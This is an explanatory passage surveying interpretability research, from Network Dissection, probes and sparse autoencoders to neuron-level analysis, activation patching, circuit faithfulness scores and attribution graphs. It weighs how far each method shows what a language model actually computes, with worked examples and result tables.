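In 2017, MIT researchers published Network Dissection, an automatic way to name the units of an image classifier. They used images in which people had outlined objects, parts and textures pixel by pixel. For each unit, the method keeps only the places where the unit responds most strongly, which make up 0.5 per cent of the area of all the images. It then compares this region $M$ with the region $L$ that people marked as, say, wheels:

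$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}$$

If the unit responds strongly over 1,000 pixels, wheels cover 1,500, and the two regions share 500, the score is 500 / 2,000 = 0.25. The method names each unit after its best-matching concept if the score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size score 0.04 when they share only about 8 per cent of their area, so a "wheel" unit may respond mostly to other things.

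The MIT team also replaced the units of one layer with random mixtures of them. The mixtures carried the same information and were just as useful for classifying images, but far fewer of them matched a concept. The individual units were therefore more readable than random mixtures, a finding that became relevant again in 2026.

A unit's name describes what activates it, but not how the network uses it. CAMEL, the Charles River Analytics system, went further by removing concepts to test their effect. In 2018 the team used autoencoders, networks that compress their input and then rebuild it, to find a small set of concepts in an image network's activations. According to Gunning and Aha, CAMEL built a causal model from the removal tests and presented it to the user as a narrative, and one demonstration was on pedestrian detection.

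Removing a concept gives much better evidence than naming it, as long as the removal doesn't affect other concepts. If a network's activations for legs overlap with its activations for pavement, removing "legs" also weakens "pavement", and the explanation may give the wrong concept as the cause.

### Why finding information is not enough

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer carries the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. The researcher runs the model on thousands of sentences, records the activation vector $h$ for each, and chooses weights $w$ and $b$ so that

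$$p(\text{plural}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

comes as close as possible to the right labels. The probe's accuracy on new sentences then measures how easily the property can be read off. All this takes is labelled examples, access to activations and one run of the model per sentence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, describe how probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain.

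Even a perfectly accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. A model that judges film reviews may encode each review's length in its activations even if length does not affect its verdict, because training did not penalise keeping that information. A large enough probe can also learn the answers itself, for example by memorising which words are plural. Researchers check for this with a control task, in which they give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe on those labels. If the probe does nearly as well on the random labels as on the real ones, its accuracy is poor evidence about the model.

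To test whether the model uses the information a probe detects, a researcher can delete from $h$ the directions the probe relies on and let the model continue. Researchers who did this to BERT in 2021 found that a probe's accuracy didn't predict how much the deletion would damage BERT's predictions. Probes can still be good monitors. For example, a probe that flags harmful requests only has to recognise them and doesn't need to explain the model's reply.

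A probe also finds only the concepts that someone thought to label.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for concepts without using labels. Anthropic (2023) argued for them on the grounds that individual neurons are not a natural unit for people to understand, because many respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs. For example, one neuron in Inception v1, an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that a network has more concepts than neurons and therefore stores them as overlapping patterns, each spread across many neurons.

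A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these patterns. The researcher picks one place in the model and records its activation vector $x$ for a very large number of tokens. The autoencoder's first half turns each vector into a much longer list of feature strengths:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W x + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second half stores a fixed vector $d_i$ of length 1 for each feature and tries to rebuild the original as a weighted sum:

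$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts $W$, $b$, $c$ and the vectors $d_i$ to minimise

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero.

For example, an activation might have only two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary might have three features with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activation exactly as 3 of the first feature plus 4 of the second, or as 5 of the third alone. The penalty is lower for the third feature alone because the total strength is 5 instead of 7. If that feature corresponds to "legal language", a person can read the activation as "legal language" with a strength of 5, which they couldn't tell from the original two numbers.

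The penalty also makes the features too weak. With $\lambda = 1$, the loss is lowest when the third feature has a strength of 4.5 instead of 5, so the rebuilt activation is 10 per cent too small. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token.

A person or another language model labels each of the autoencoder's features by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, point out that this shows when a feature is active but not what it does to the output. Researchers can also amplify a feature and observe how the output changes. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, the model brought the bridge into almost every answer. This proves that the feature can affect the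 text when amplified far above its usual strength, but it doesn't establish that the feature shaped an ordinary answer.

### The limits of learned features

The rebuilt activations never exactly match the originals. OpenAI's 2024 autoencoder for GPT-4 had 16 million features, but when OpenAI ran GPT-4 on the rebuilt activations, performance fell to that of a model trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power. An explanation that lists the active features leaves out whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild, and the list doesn't show how much that mattered for a particular answer.

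The features are somewhat arbitrary. Barez and colleagues describe several ways dictionaries fail. Some features are dead, meaning they almost never activate. This was true of about 65 per cent of the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. A feature can also split into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows. Sometimes one feature replaces another on certain inputs. For example, a feature for words beginning with S can stay inactive on "short" because the feature for "short" already covers the initial S. A user who sees that the S feature was inactive would then draw the wrong conclusion.

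The features also vary between training runs. When researchers trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights, the autoencoders shared about 30 per cent of their features. Two people using different runs could therefore explain the same answer with largely different features.

In 2025, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. The features scored about as well on the usual automatic measures of interpretability as features from trained models. One possible reason is that text is already structured. A random network gives "Tuesday" a distinctive vector, so a feature can respond to "Tuesday" even though the network has learned nothing about days. Random networks may also create some of this structure.

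This is the randomisation test that guided backpropagation failed, applied to features. Some features from trained models clearly did come from learned computation, so sparse autoencoders still have some value. But a sensible label and a good average score cannot establish that a particular feature reflects what the model learned.

Sparse autoencoders have also done badly against simpler methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported in March 2025 that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than probes built on autoencoder features, particularly for kinds of request missing from the training examples. The team then gave the technique lower priority. AxBench, a benchmark from the same year, compared ways to detect a concept and to steer a model's text towards it. Prompting was best for steering. For detection, one of the best methods subtracted the average activation on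 text without the concept from the average on text with it. Autoencoders were not competitive at either task. These comparisons favour the simpler methods in one respect, because the researcher already knew which concept to look for.

One proposed fix is to divide ideas into fewer pieces. WebWire's *Facilitating Audits of Language Models*, a press release from the Canadian AI institute Mila, describes CLVQ-VAE, a tool that assigns each activation to a single dictionary entry. Words such as "great", "awesome" and "superb" fall under one concept of praise. Removing one concept reduced a classifier's accuracy by up to 93 per cent. People who saw only a word cloud of the concept correctly guessed the model's decision 78 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for an older clustering method.

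The drop in accuracy is good evidence that the classifier depended on something in that cluster, but Mila goes further and takes it as proof that the concept was the main trigger. The 93 per cent figure is also the largest drop, not a typical one. Mila reports that four AI judges preferred CLVQ-VAE's explanations about two-thirds of the time, but they were choosing the most convincing explanation, which measures only plausibility.

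A deeper objection is to the assumption that a concept is a direction in activation space, and that moving further in that direction means more of the concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards four different tasks depending on how strongly it is added. He also trained two vectors that each steer towards one task but together steer towards an unrelated third. A label such as "legal language" would be badly misleading for vectors like these. Hewitt optimised them to behave this way, and the directions found by autoencoders may not do the same. Even so, the experiment shows that a researcher who has tested a feature at one strength can't assume its label holds at another.

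### Attribution scores for features

Thousands of features may be relevant to an answer, and testing each one by intervention is slow. Xie and Al-Moubayed asked whether attribution methods could find the important ones instead. They used GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features.

They first trained probes to predict from the features whether a film review was positive. They then scored each feature's contribution to the probe's prediction with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input. To test each feature's causal effect, they increased it inside GPT-2 and measured how the gap between the logits for "wonderful" and "awful" changed. They compared every edited run with one that used the autoencoder's unedited reconstruction of the activations, so that reconstruction error would not be counted as an effect of the edit.

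The table gives rank correlations across 116 features for a probe with one hidden layer.

| Method | With the size of the causal effect | With its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the two correlations of 0.28 were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and a correlation that low accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the rankings. The three methods correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them has identified what causes the model's behaviour, because all three do similar arithmetic on the same probe and its errors can easily affect them all.

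The design makes some disagreement likely, because the scores explain the probe while the interventions measure GPT-2, and a probe may rely on information that GPT-2 does not use. SHAP could be describing the probe perfectly, so the result does not refute SHAP in general. It still matters to anyone who uses such scores to infer why the language model produces its outputs.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP scored an affected feature above an unaffected one 79 per cent of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, this fell to 52 per cent, barely better than chance. They suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. The features may therefore carry relevant information even if ablating one of them has no visible effect.

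The causal measure was also imperfect, since the gap between "wonderful" and "awful" moved in the expected direction for only 77 per cent of deletions and 70 per cent of additions. The study covers just one layer of one small model on one task.

### The return to individual neurons

Neurons are already part of the model, so using them instead of learned features avoids training a second network and introduces no reconstruction error. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of units as autoencoder features. Sparsity had been a main reason for preferring the features.

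The idea reached a much wider audience in October, when Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence against neurons, some of which he had helped produce. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now explains the neuron for cats and cars as responding to a V shape they share.

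According to Cammarata, most other mixed neurons grow by association. During training, one neuron came to detect "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call these unrelated. The network's architecture also affects how easy its neurons are to interpret. When Cammarata retrained Inception v1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

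Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "neuron poles". Based on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of these poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

Cammarata acknowledges that these numbers depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be for the auditor to ignore it. An imaginative auditor can also find a connection between almost any two topics after the fact. So the percentage is less useful than tests of whether a description predicts what the neuron does.

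Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, ran such tests at Goodfire on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a description of each. Given only the description, a judge model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, though this was fairly easy because the alternative was random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that the best possible simulation could have repaired. This is one of the better tests of a description, because one that merely sounded right would not restore the model's performance.

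Tigges and colleagues also found that few neurons matter at any moment. The model is a mixture of experts, so each layer sends each token to a few of its many small feed-forward networks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. They concede that some neurons are mixed.

In the Anthropic paper *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a prompt about a password cracker and to one about the fourth Gospel. The prompts are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards "John", for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1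 per cent of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's. The John neuron has one effect on the output, but a user who knew only that it was active could not tell which John the output referred to.

Facts are also spread across many neurons. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them before the model got a fact wrong, although most of those neurons represented related concepts. Explaining even a simple answer may therefore require a long list of neurons.

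*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post from a pseudonymous account, measures how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active per token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post also finds that Goodfire's figure for the share of active neurons kept rises from 7.8 per cent to a less impressive 18 per cent or so when it includes the shared expert, which processes every token and which Goodfire left untouched.

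This source is weak and has no track record, but the number of neurons is a real problem for explanation. Even if each of the 286,000 neurons had a perfect one-line label, no one could read all the labels for a single token. Most neurons presumably contribute very little to any particular answer, so someone would still have to work out which ones to report.

The dispute about superposition may be partly about which part of the model is being discussed. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models compress overlapping concepts into the vector that passes from layer to layer, but not into the neurons. That vector is much shorter than the combined list of neurons that read from it and write to it, so compression is more necessary there. If this is right, neurons could be readable even if interpreting the vector still required something like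 a sparse autoencoder.

According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of a top model's inner workings. There is no agreed way to measure such a percentage, but Hilton's complaint can be true even if most neurons are readable, because knowing what each part responds to does not explain how the parts produce an answer.

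Neurons have a mixed record so far on practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. That seems good for units that need no extra training and are available to anyone with an open-weight model.

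### Models built to be readable

Developers can build readable units into a model instead of searching for them after training. Small changes sometimes help. For example, using an activation function called SoLU raised the share of neurons that a person could quickly interpret from 35 to 60 per cent without hurting performance, although it may have made the remaining neurons harder to interpret. More ambitious designs change what the model can compute.

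A **concept-bottleneck model** first scores a list of named concepts and then calculates its answer from those scores. For a film review, it might score "praises the acting" at 0.9 and "complains about the plot" at 0.4. If the weights on these concepts are +2 and −3, the verdict is 1.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, or mildly positive. The user can see each concept's exact contribution, correct a wrong score and recalculate the verdict.

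A short list of named concepts works for classification, but it can't determine which of 100,000 tokens comes next. CB-LLMs, which researchers at the University of California, San Diego, introduced in 2024, therefore add unnamed units alongside the units for named concepts when generating text. Training is meant to keep information about the named concepts out of the unnamed units, but the model still relies heavily on those units to choose words.

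OpenAI described **weight-sparse transformers** in November 2025. Training sets all but the largest weights to zero after every step, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. Each neuron then connects to few others, so training is less able to spread a concept across many neurons. In a model that completes Python code, for example, one neuron responds to quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. At the same quality of prediction, the parts of the model needed for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models. The models have no list of concepts, so people still have to name the units and check what they do.

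**Steerling-8B** is the largest attempt to build named concepts into a language model. Guide Labs released it in February 2026. Julius Adebayo, who leads the company, also led the work on sanity checks for saliency maps. Before choosing a token, the model splits its internal vector into about 33,000 concepts learned from labelled text, about 100,000 discovered during training, and a remainder. Each part adds to the logits separately, so the software can calculate how much each concept contributed to a token. Users can also suppress a concept without retraining the model and see how the text changes.

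| Design | Size | Cost in performance or computing | What the named concepts leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-LLMs | Up to 8 billion parameters | Little loss of accuracy in classification | How the model scores the concepts, and the unnamed units used to generate text |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Up to tens of millions of non-zero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power of an ordinary model of equal ability | There are no named concepts until researchers label the units |
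| Steerling-8B | 8 billion parameters | Guide Labs reports results in the range of models trained on two to seven times as much data | How the model computes the concepts, and the remainder |

Guide Labs reports that the concepts account for more than 84 per cent of the contribution to each token. That figure includes the discovered concepts, which someone has to label afterwards, with the same risks as for autoencoder features. An 8-billion-parameter transformer still computes all the concept strengths, so the explanation can show exactly how "medical advice" raised the probability of "dose" without showing why the model treated the prompt as a request for medical advice. DARPA's CLARA programme faces the same difficulty when logical rules do arithmetic on digits that a neural network has identified.

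A unit can also carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Concept scores are continuous numbers, and training can encode extra information in them, which researchers call leakage. For example, the score for "praise for the acting" might vary slightly with the film's genre, and the final step could learn to use that variation. A developer can check for leakage by replacing the scores with yes-or-no judgements from human readers. If accuracy falls sharply even though the judgements are right, the model was relying on information that the names don't describe.

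## Circuits: tracing how internal components produce an answer

To explain how a model's parts work together to produce an answer, researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they propose as the mechanism of one behaviour. They can test the proposal by checking whether the model behaves in much the same way when only the circuit is working normally.

### Patching one activation

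The basic tool is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. The classic example uses GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Khadka's *MechRL* (2026) gives the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "John". Changing the second "Mary" to "John" makes "Mary" the right answer. The researcher runs both prompts, then reruns the original with one activation copied from the changed prompt's run. The logits in this table are invented, but a gap of 3.5 is close to the real average.

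| Run | Prompt ends with | Replaced activation | Logit of "John" minus logit of "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | "Mary gave a drink to" | None | 3.5 |
| Altered | "John gave a drink to" | None | −3.5 |
| Patched | "Mary gave a drink to" | One head's output at the last word, copied from the altered run | 1.4 |

The patch moved the gap by 2.1 points, which is 30 per cent of the 7-point difference between the two prompts. A head that only encodes that the sentence is about shopping has nearly the same output in both runs, so patching it would change almost nothing. Patching each of the 144 heads in turn shows which ones carry information about who gave the drink.

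### A circuit of 26 heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this kind of experiment to work out how GPT-2 small chooses the name. Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average gap of 3.56. The altered prompts contained three unrelated names, so no name appeared twice. The paper also introduced path patching, which sends the replaced activation only along chosen routes, for example straight to the logits rather than through other heads. This distinguishes the heads that write the answer from the heads that influence those heads.

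"Interpretability in the Wild" works backwards from the logits to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three "name mover" heads at the last word attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Earlier heads detect that "John" is repeated, and four others stop the name movers from attending to it. The full circuit has 26 heads, including some that push against the right answer.

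The heads that detect the repetition mostly pass on where the repeated name first appeared, rather than which name it is. When Wang and colleagues changed only the position signal, the logit gap fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the heads that receive it. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

In another experiment, switching off all three name movers reduced the logit gap by only 5 per cent, because "backup" heads took over the copying. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) compares this with how zebra finches recover from brain damage. Temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts a finch's song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. In both cases, the effect of an intervention depends on how the rest of the system responds, so a small effect doesn't prove that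 a component is unimportant.

To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name prompts. The logit gap fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of it. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model to see whether the two would still behave alike. The two did when the researchers chose heads at random or by type, but a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made the two gaps differ by as much as 3.09, so the circuit was clearly missing something. The circuit also doesn't explain what the feed-forward networks do, because the researchers left them all running, yet GPT-2 small cannot do the task without the ones after the first layer.

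### Automated search and the faithfulness score

Automated methods usually search for connections, or edges, instead of whole heads. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges if each one links a component's output to a later component's input. ACDC, an early method, tests them one at a time. It replaces an edge's value with the one from the altered prompt and measures how much the model's output probabilities change. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge.

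Edge attribution patching avoids most of these runs by estimating the effects from gradients:

$$\text{effect of edge } e \approx (a_e^{\text{altered}} - a_e^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_e}$$

Here $a_e$ is the activation that the edge carries and $L$ is the quantity the researcher cares about, such as the logit gap. One backward pass gives the gradient for every edge. Like integrated gradients, a more accurate version called EAP-IG reduces the problem of saturation by averaging the gradient over several steps between the altered and clean inputs. The method then builds a circuit from the edges with the largest estimated effects and removes any that no longer connect to the rest.

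A circuit's faithfulness score measures how closely its output matches the full model's when everything outside it is patched. One common version uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

$$f = 1 - \frac{\text{KL}(\text{model, circuit})}{\text{KL}(\text{model, empty circuit})}$$

If the divergence is 2.0 with every edge patched and 0.2 with the circuit working, the score is 0.9. Another version replaces the divergence with performance on the task, such as the average logit gap $m$:

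$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{empty}}}{m_{\text{model}} - m_{\text{empty}}}$$

This version can exceed 1, because a circuit may favour the right name more strongly than the model does. Both versions depend on what replaces the missing activations. In a later test, the 26-head circuit's $F$ was 0.956 with average activations but 0.644 with activations from individual three-name prompts.

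The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compares search methods on a common set of four tasks and five models. Its circuit track measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes and takes the area under the curve, so that choosing a convenient size cannot raise a method's score. Attribution methods and methods that learn which edges to keep did best on this track. A second track tests methods for locating where a model stores a particular variable. A method trained with labels did best there, and features from sparse autoencoders were no better than neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, found that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects improved the circuits further.

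All these methods need a new search for each behaviour. Khadka trained a program to prune GPT-2 small's edges on twelve behaviours, then tested it on seven new ones without further training. It found circuits of 480 to 1,175 edges, which contained most or all of the heads identified in earlier studies. It still didn't match a separate search for each behaviour on circuit size or computation required. People also still have to work out what the edges in each circuit compute.

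### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

In DARPA's programme, explanations helped users most when the AI was wrong. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested whether circuits can explain a model's errors. They took 100,000 name-choosing prompts, of which GPT-2 small got 884 wrong, and checked how often each circuit chose the same name as the model. For the results in the table, they replaced activations outside the circuit with average values. The Edge Pruning method learns which edges to keep.

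| Circuit | Size | $F$ | Same answer when the model was right | Same answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that always gave the right one would score 100 per cent in the fourth column and zero in the last. Most of these circuits come close to that, which means they describe a way of doing the task that differs slightly from GPT-2 small's. An overall average hides the difference because the model rarely makes errors. The 26-head circuit, for example, agrees with the model on almost 99 per cent of all prompts.

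The rarity of errors only partly explains why circuits reproduce them poorly. Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about 2 billion parameters, gave wrong answers to 38 per cent of the multiple-choice science questions used in one search. A circuit with 1 per cent of the model's edges still matched 80.3 per cent of its right answers but only 54.4 per cent of its wrong ones. Giving errors half the weight in ACDC's search on the name task raised agreement on errors from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but lowered agreement on right answers from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

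Models also tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and a circuit's small inaccuracies can flip a near-tie. Zhang and colleagues controlled for this by comparing errors with right answers that had been equally close. For Llama 3.1 8B on the harder science questions, a circuit with 2 per cent of the edges matched 46.7 per cent of the close right answers and 54.9 per cent of the errors, so it reproduced close decisions poorly whether or not the model was right. On the name task, however, the gap between right answers and errors hardly changed when only close right answers were counted. The 26-head circuit matched 94.9 per cent of those answers and 14.8 per cent of the errors.

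Zhang and colleagues then searched for the missing parts and added 63 head outputs, at particular positions, to the 26-head circuit. They tested the extended circuit on 26,000 new prompts. Its agreement with the full model rose from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent on prompts the model got wrong, and fell by only 0.41 points on prompts the model got right. Adding similar outputs at random raised agreement on errors to between 17 and 41 per cent. Biasing the original circuit towards the wrong name, until it lost as many right answers as the extended circuit, raised that agreement to 20 per cent. So the added outputs restored something specific to the model's mistakes.

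The researchers could partly identify what it was. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", GPT-2 small wrongly predicts Courtney. The added heads pass on information about the object, which weakens the signal that normally steers the name movers away from the repeated name. When the researchers replaced that information with the corresponding information from a sentence about a snack, the extended circuit predicted the right name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. They don't know which property of the object matters. The circuit also more than tripled in size, and its three-step account of the task now needs an exception for some objects.

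### Higher scores for worse circuits

Many candidate circuits can fit the same behaviour, and researchers use the faithfulness score to choose between them. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tested that choice on four tasks, three with GPT-2 small and one with a four-layer transformer without feed-forward networks. Each of four search methods produced up to 30 circuits per task, all the same size. The study scored every circuit by KL divergence on 100 prompts, then measured its behaviour on 100 new prompts, mostly by how often it gave the full model's answer.

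When the activations outside the circuit came from other prompts, the worse circuit in a pair got the higher score in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of comparisons, depending on the search method. Choosing the higher-scoring circuit in these cases usually reduced agreement only slightly, by an average of 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points, or about one or two prompts in a hundred. Some reversals are expected, because a circuit can change a close answer by shifting the probabilities a little, or shift them a lot without changing any answer.

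When the researchers replaced the missing activations with zeros, the share of wrong choices across the four methods rose from 18.0 to 41.2 per cent. The study also used small models trained to contain a known mechanism. In one of them, replacing activations with zeros led to the wrong choice in 72 per cent of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered copy. In those cases, the higher-scoring circuit matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the other circuit.

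The study attributes such errors to **context distortion**. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the model. The test replaces those signals, so the components run on combinations of inputs that never occur in ordinary use. Suppose one circuit contains the real name movers, but they rely on a steady signal from a head outside it, so replacing that signal disrupts them. A second circuit with less relevant heads may be disrupted less and score higher.

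To test this explanation, the researchers selected 100 wrong choices that had persisted on both sets of prompts and restored some of the full model's signals without changing the circuits. This reversed 96 of the 100 choices, and in 60 cases restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of missing connections was enough. The researchers tried up to 50 combinations per case, which made a reversal easier to find, but each reversal also had to work on the new prompts. This is good evidence that the altered context contributes to the wrong choices. It doesn't provide a better score, because the restored signals may contain information that the circuit could not have computed by itself.

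Measuring behaviour also involves replacing the signals outside the circuit, so neither ranking shows how the components work in an undisturbed model.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

A head can do different jobs on different prompts, so some researchers build circuits from features instead. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as features but doesn't show how one layer's features produce the next layer's. A transcoder shows this for the feed-forward networks. It predicts a network's output from its input using a small number of active features, so it replaces a step of the computation.

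Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the model's vector at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ lists the strengths of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted output of its feed-forward network. JumpReLU sets every strength below a threshold to zero. Training penalises prediction errors and active features.

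Replacing all of a model's feed-forward networks with the transcoder gives a **replacement model**. For a small 18-layer model, a replacement with 10 million features chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, since the original model was right but less than 80 per cent confident on them. Still, an explanation of the replacement alone would often have explained a token that the original did not choose.

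Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They copy the attention weights from the original model's run and add back the difference between each real output and the replacement's prediction of it. These corrections guarantee that the replacement's final output matches the original's exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

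An **attribution graph** shows how the corrected version reaches one token. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the possible output tokens and the corrections, which they call error nodes. The weight of a connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is the strength of $s$ multiplied by a fixed weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2. A feature's incoming contributions add up to its input before the threshold. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so the graph can show that an error affected the answer but not where the error came from.

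Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues add up each node's influence on the answer along every path, much as CAGE does for sentences, and remove the nodes with little influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram. They don't measure how much of the behaviour the final diagram explains.

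Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than errors. The replacement score counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the answer entirely through features. The completeness score is more lenient and gives partial credit for each step. One graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports that after a single fact in a model was edited, the old transcoder's replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about that fact, but completeness fell by only 0.06, apparently because the error nodes absorbed what the transcoder could no longer represent.

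Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not published. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter and cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Many of the failures involve attention, because the graph takes the attention weights as given. When the model is asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, it answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature that responds to text after "(b)" but doesn't show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. Another prompt, written in scrambled spelling, was a request for malware. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace why the model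 refused.

### What an incomplete mechanism can predict

An incomplete circuit can still be right about what it includes. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the aim of circuit discovery as predicting how an intervention changes the model's behaviour, and incomplete circuits have done fairly well at this.

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph shows "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce the answer. It also shows a direct path from Dallas to Austin. To test whether the Texas step matters, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento".

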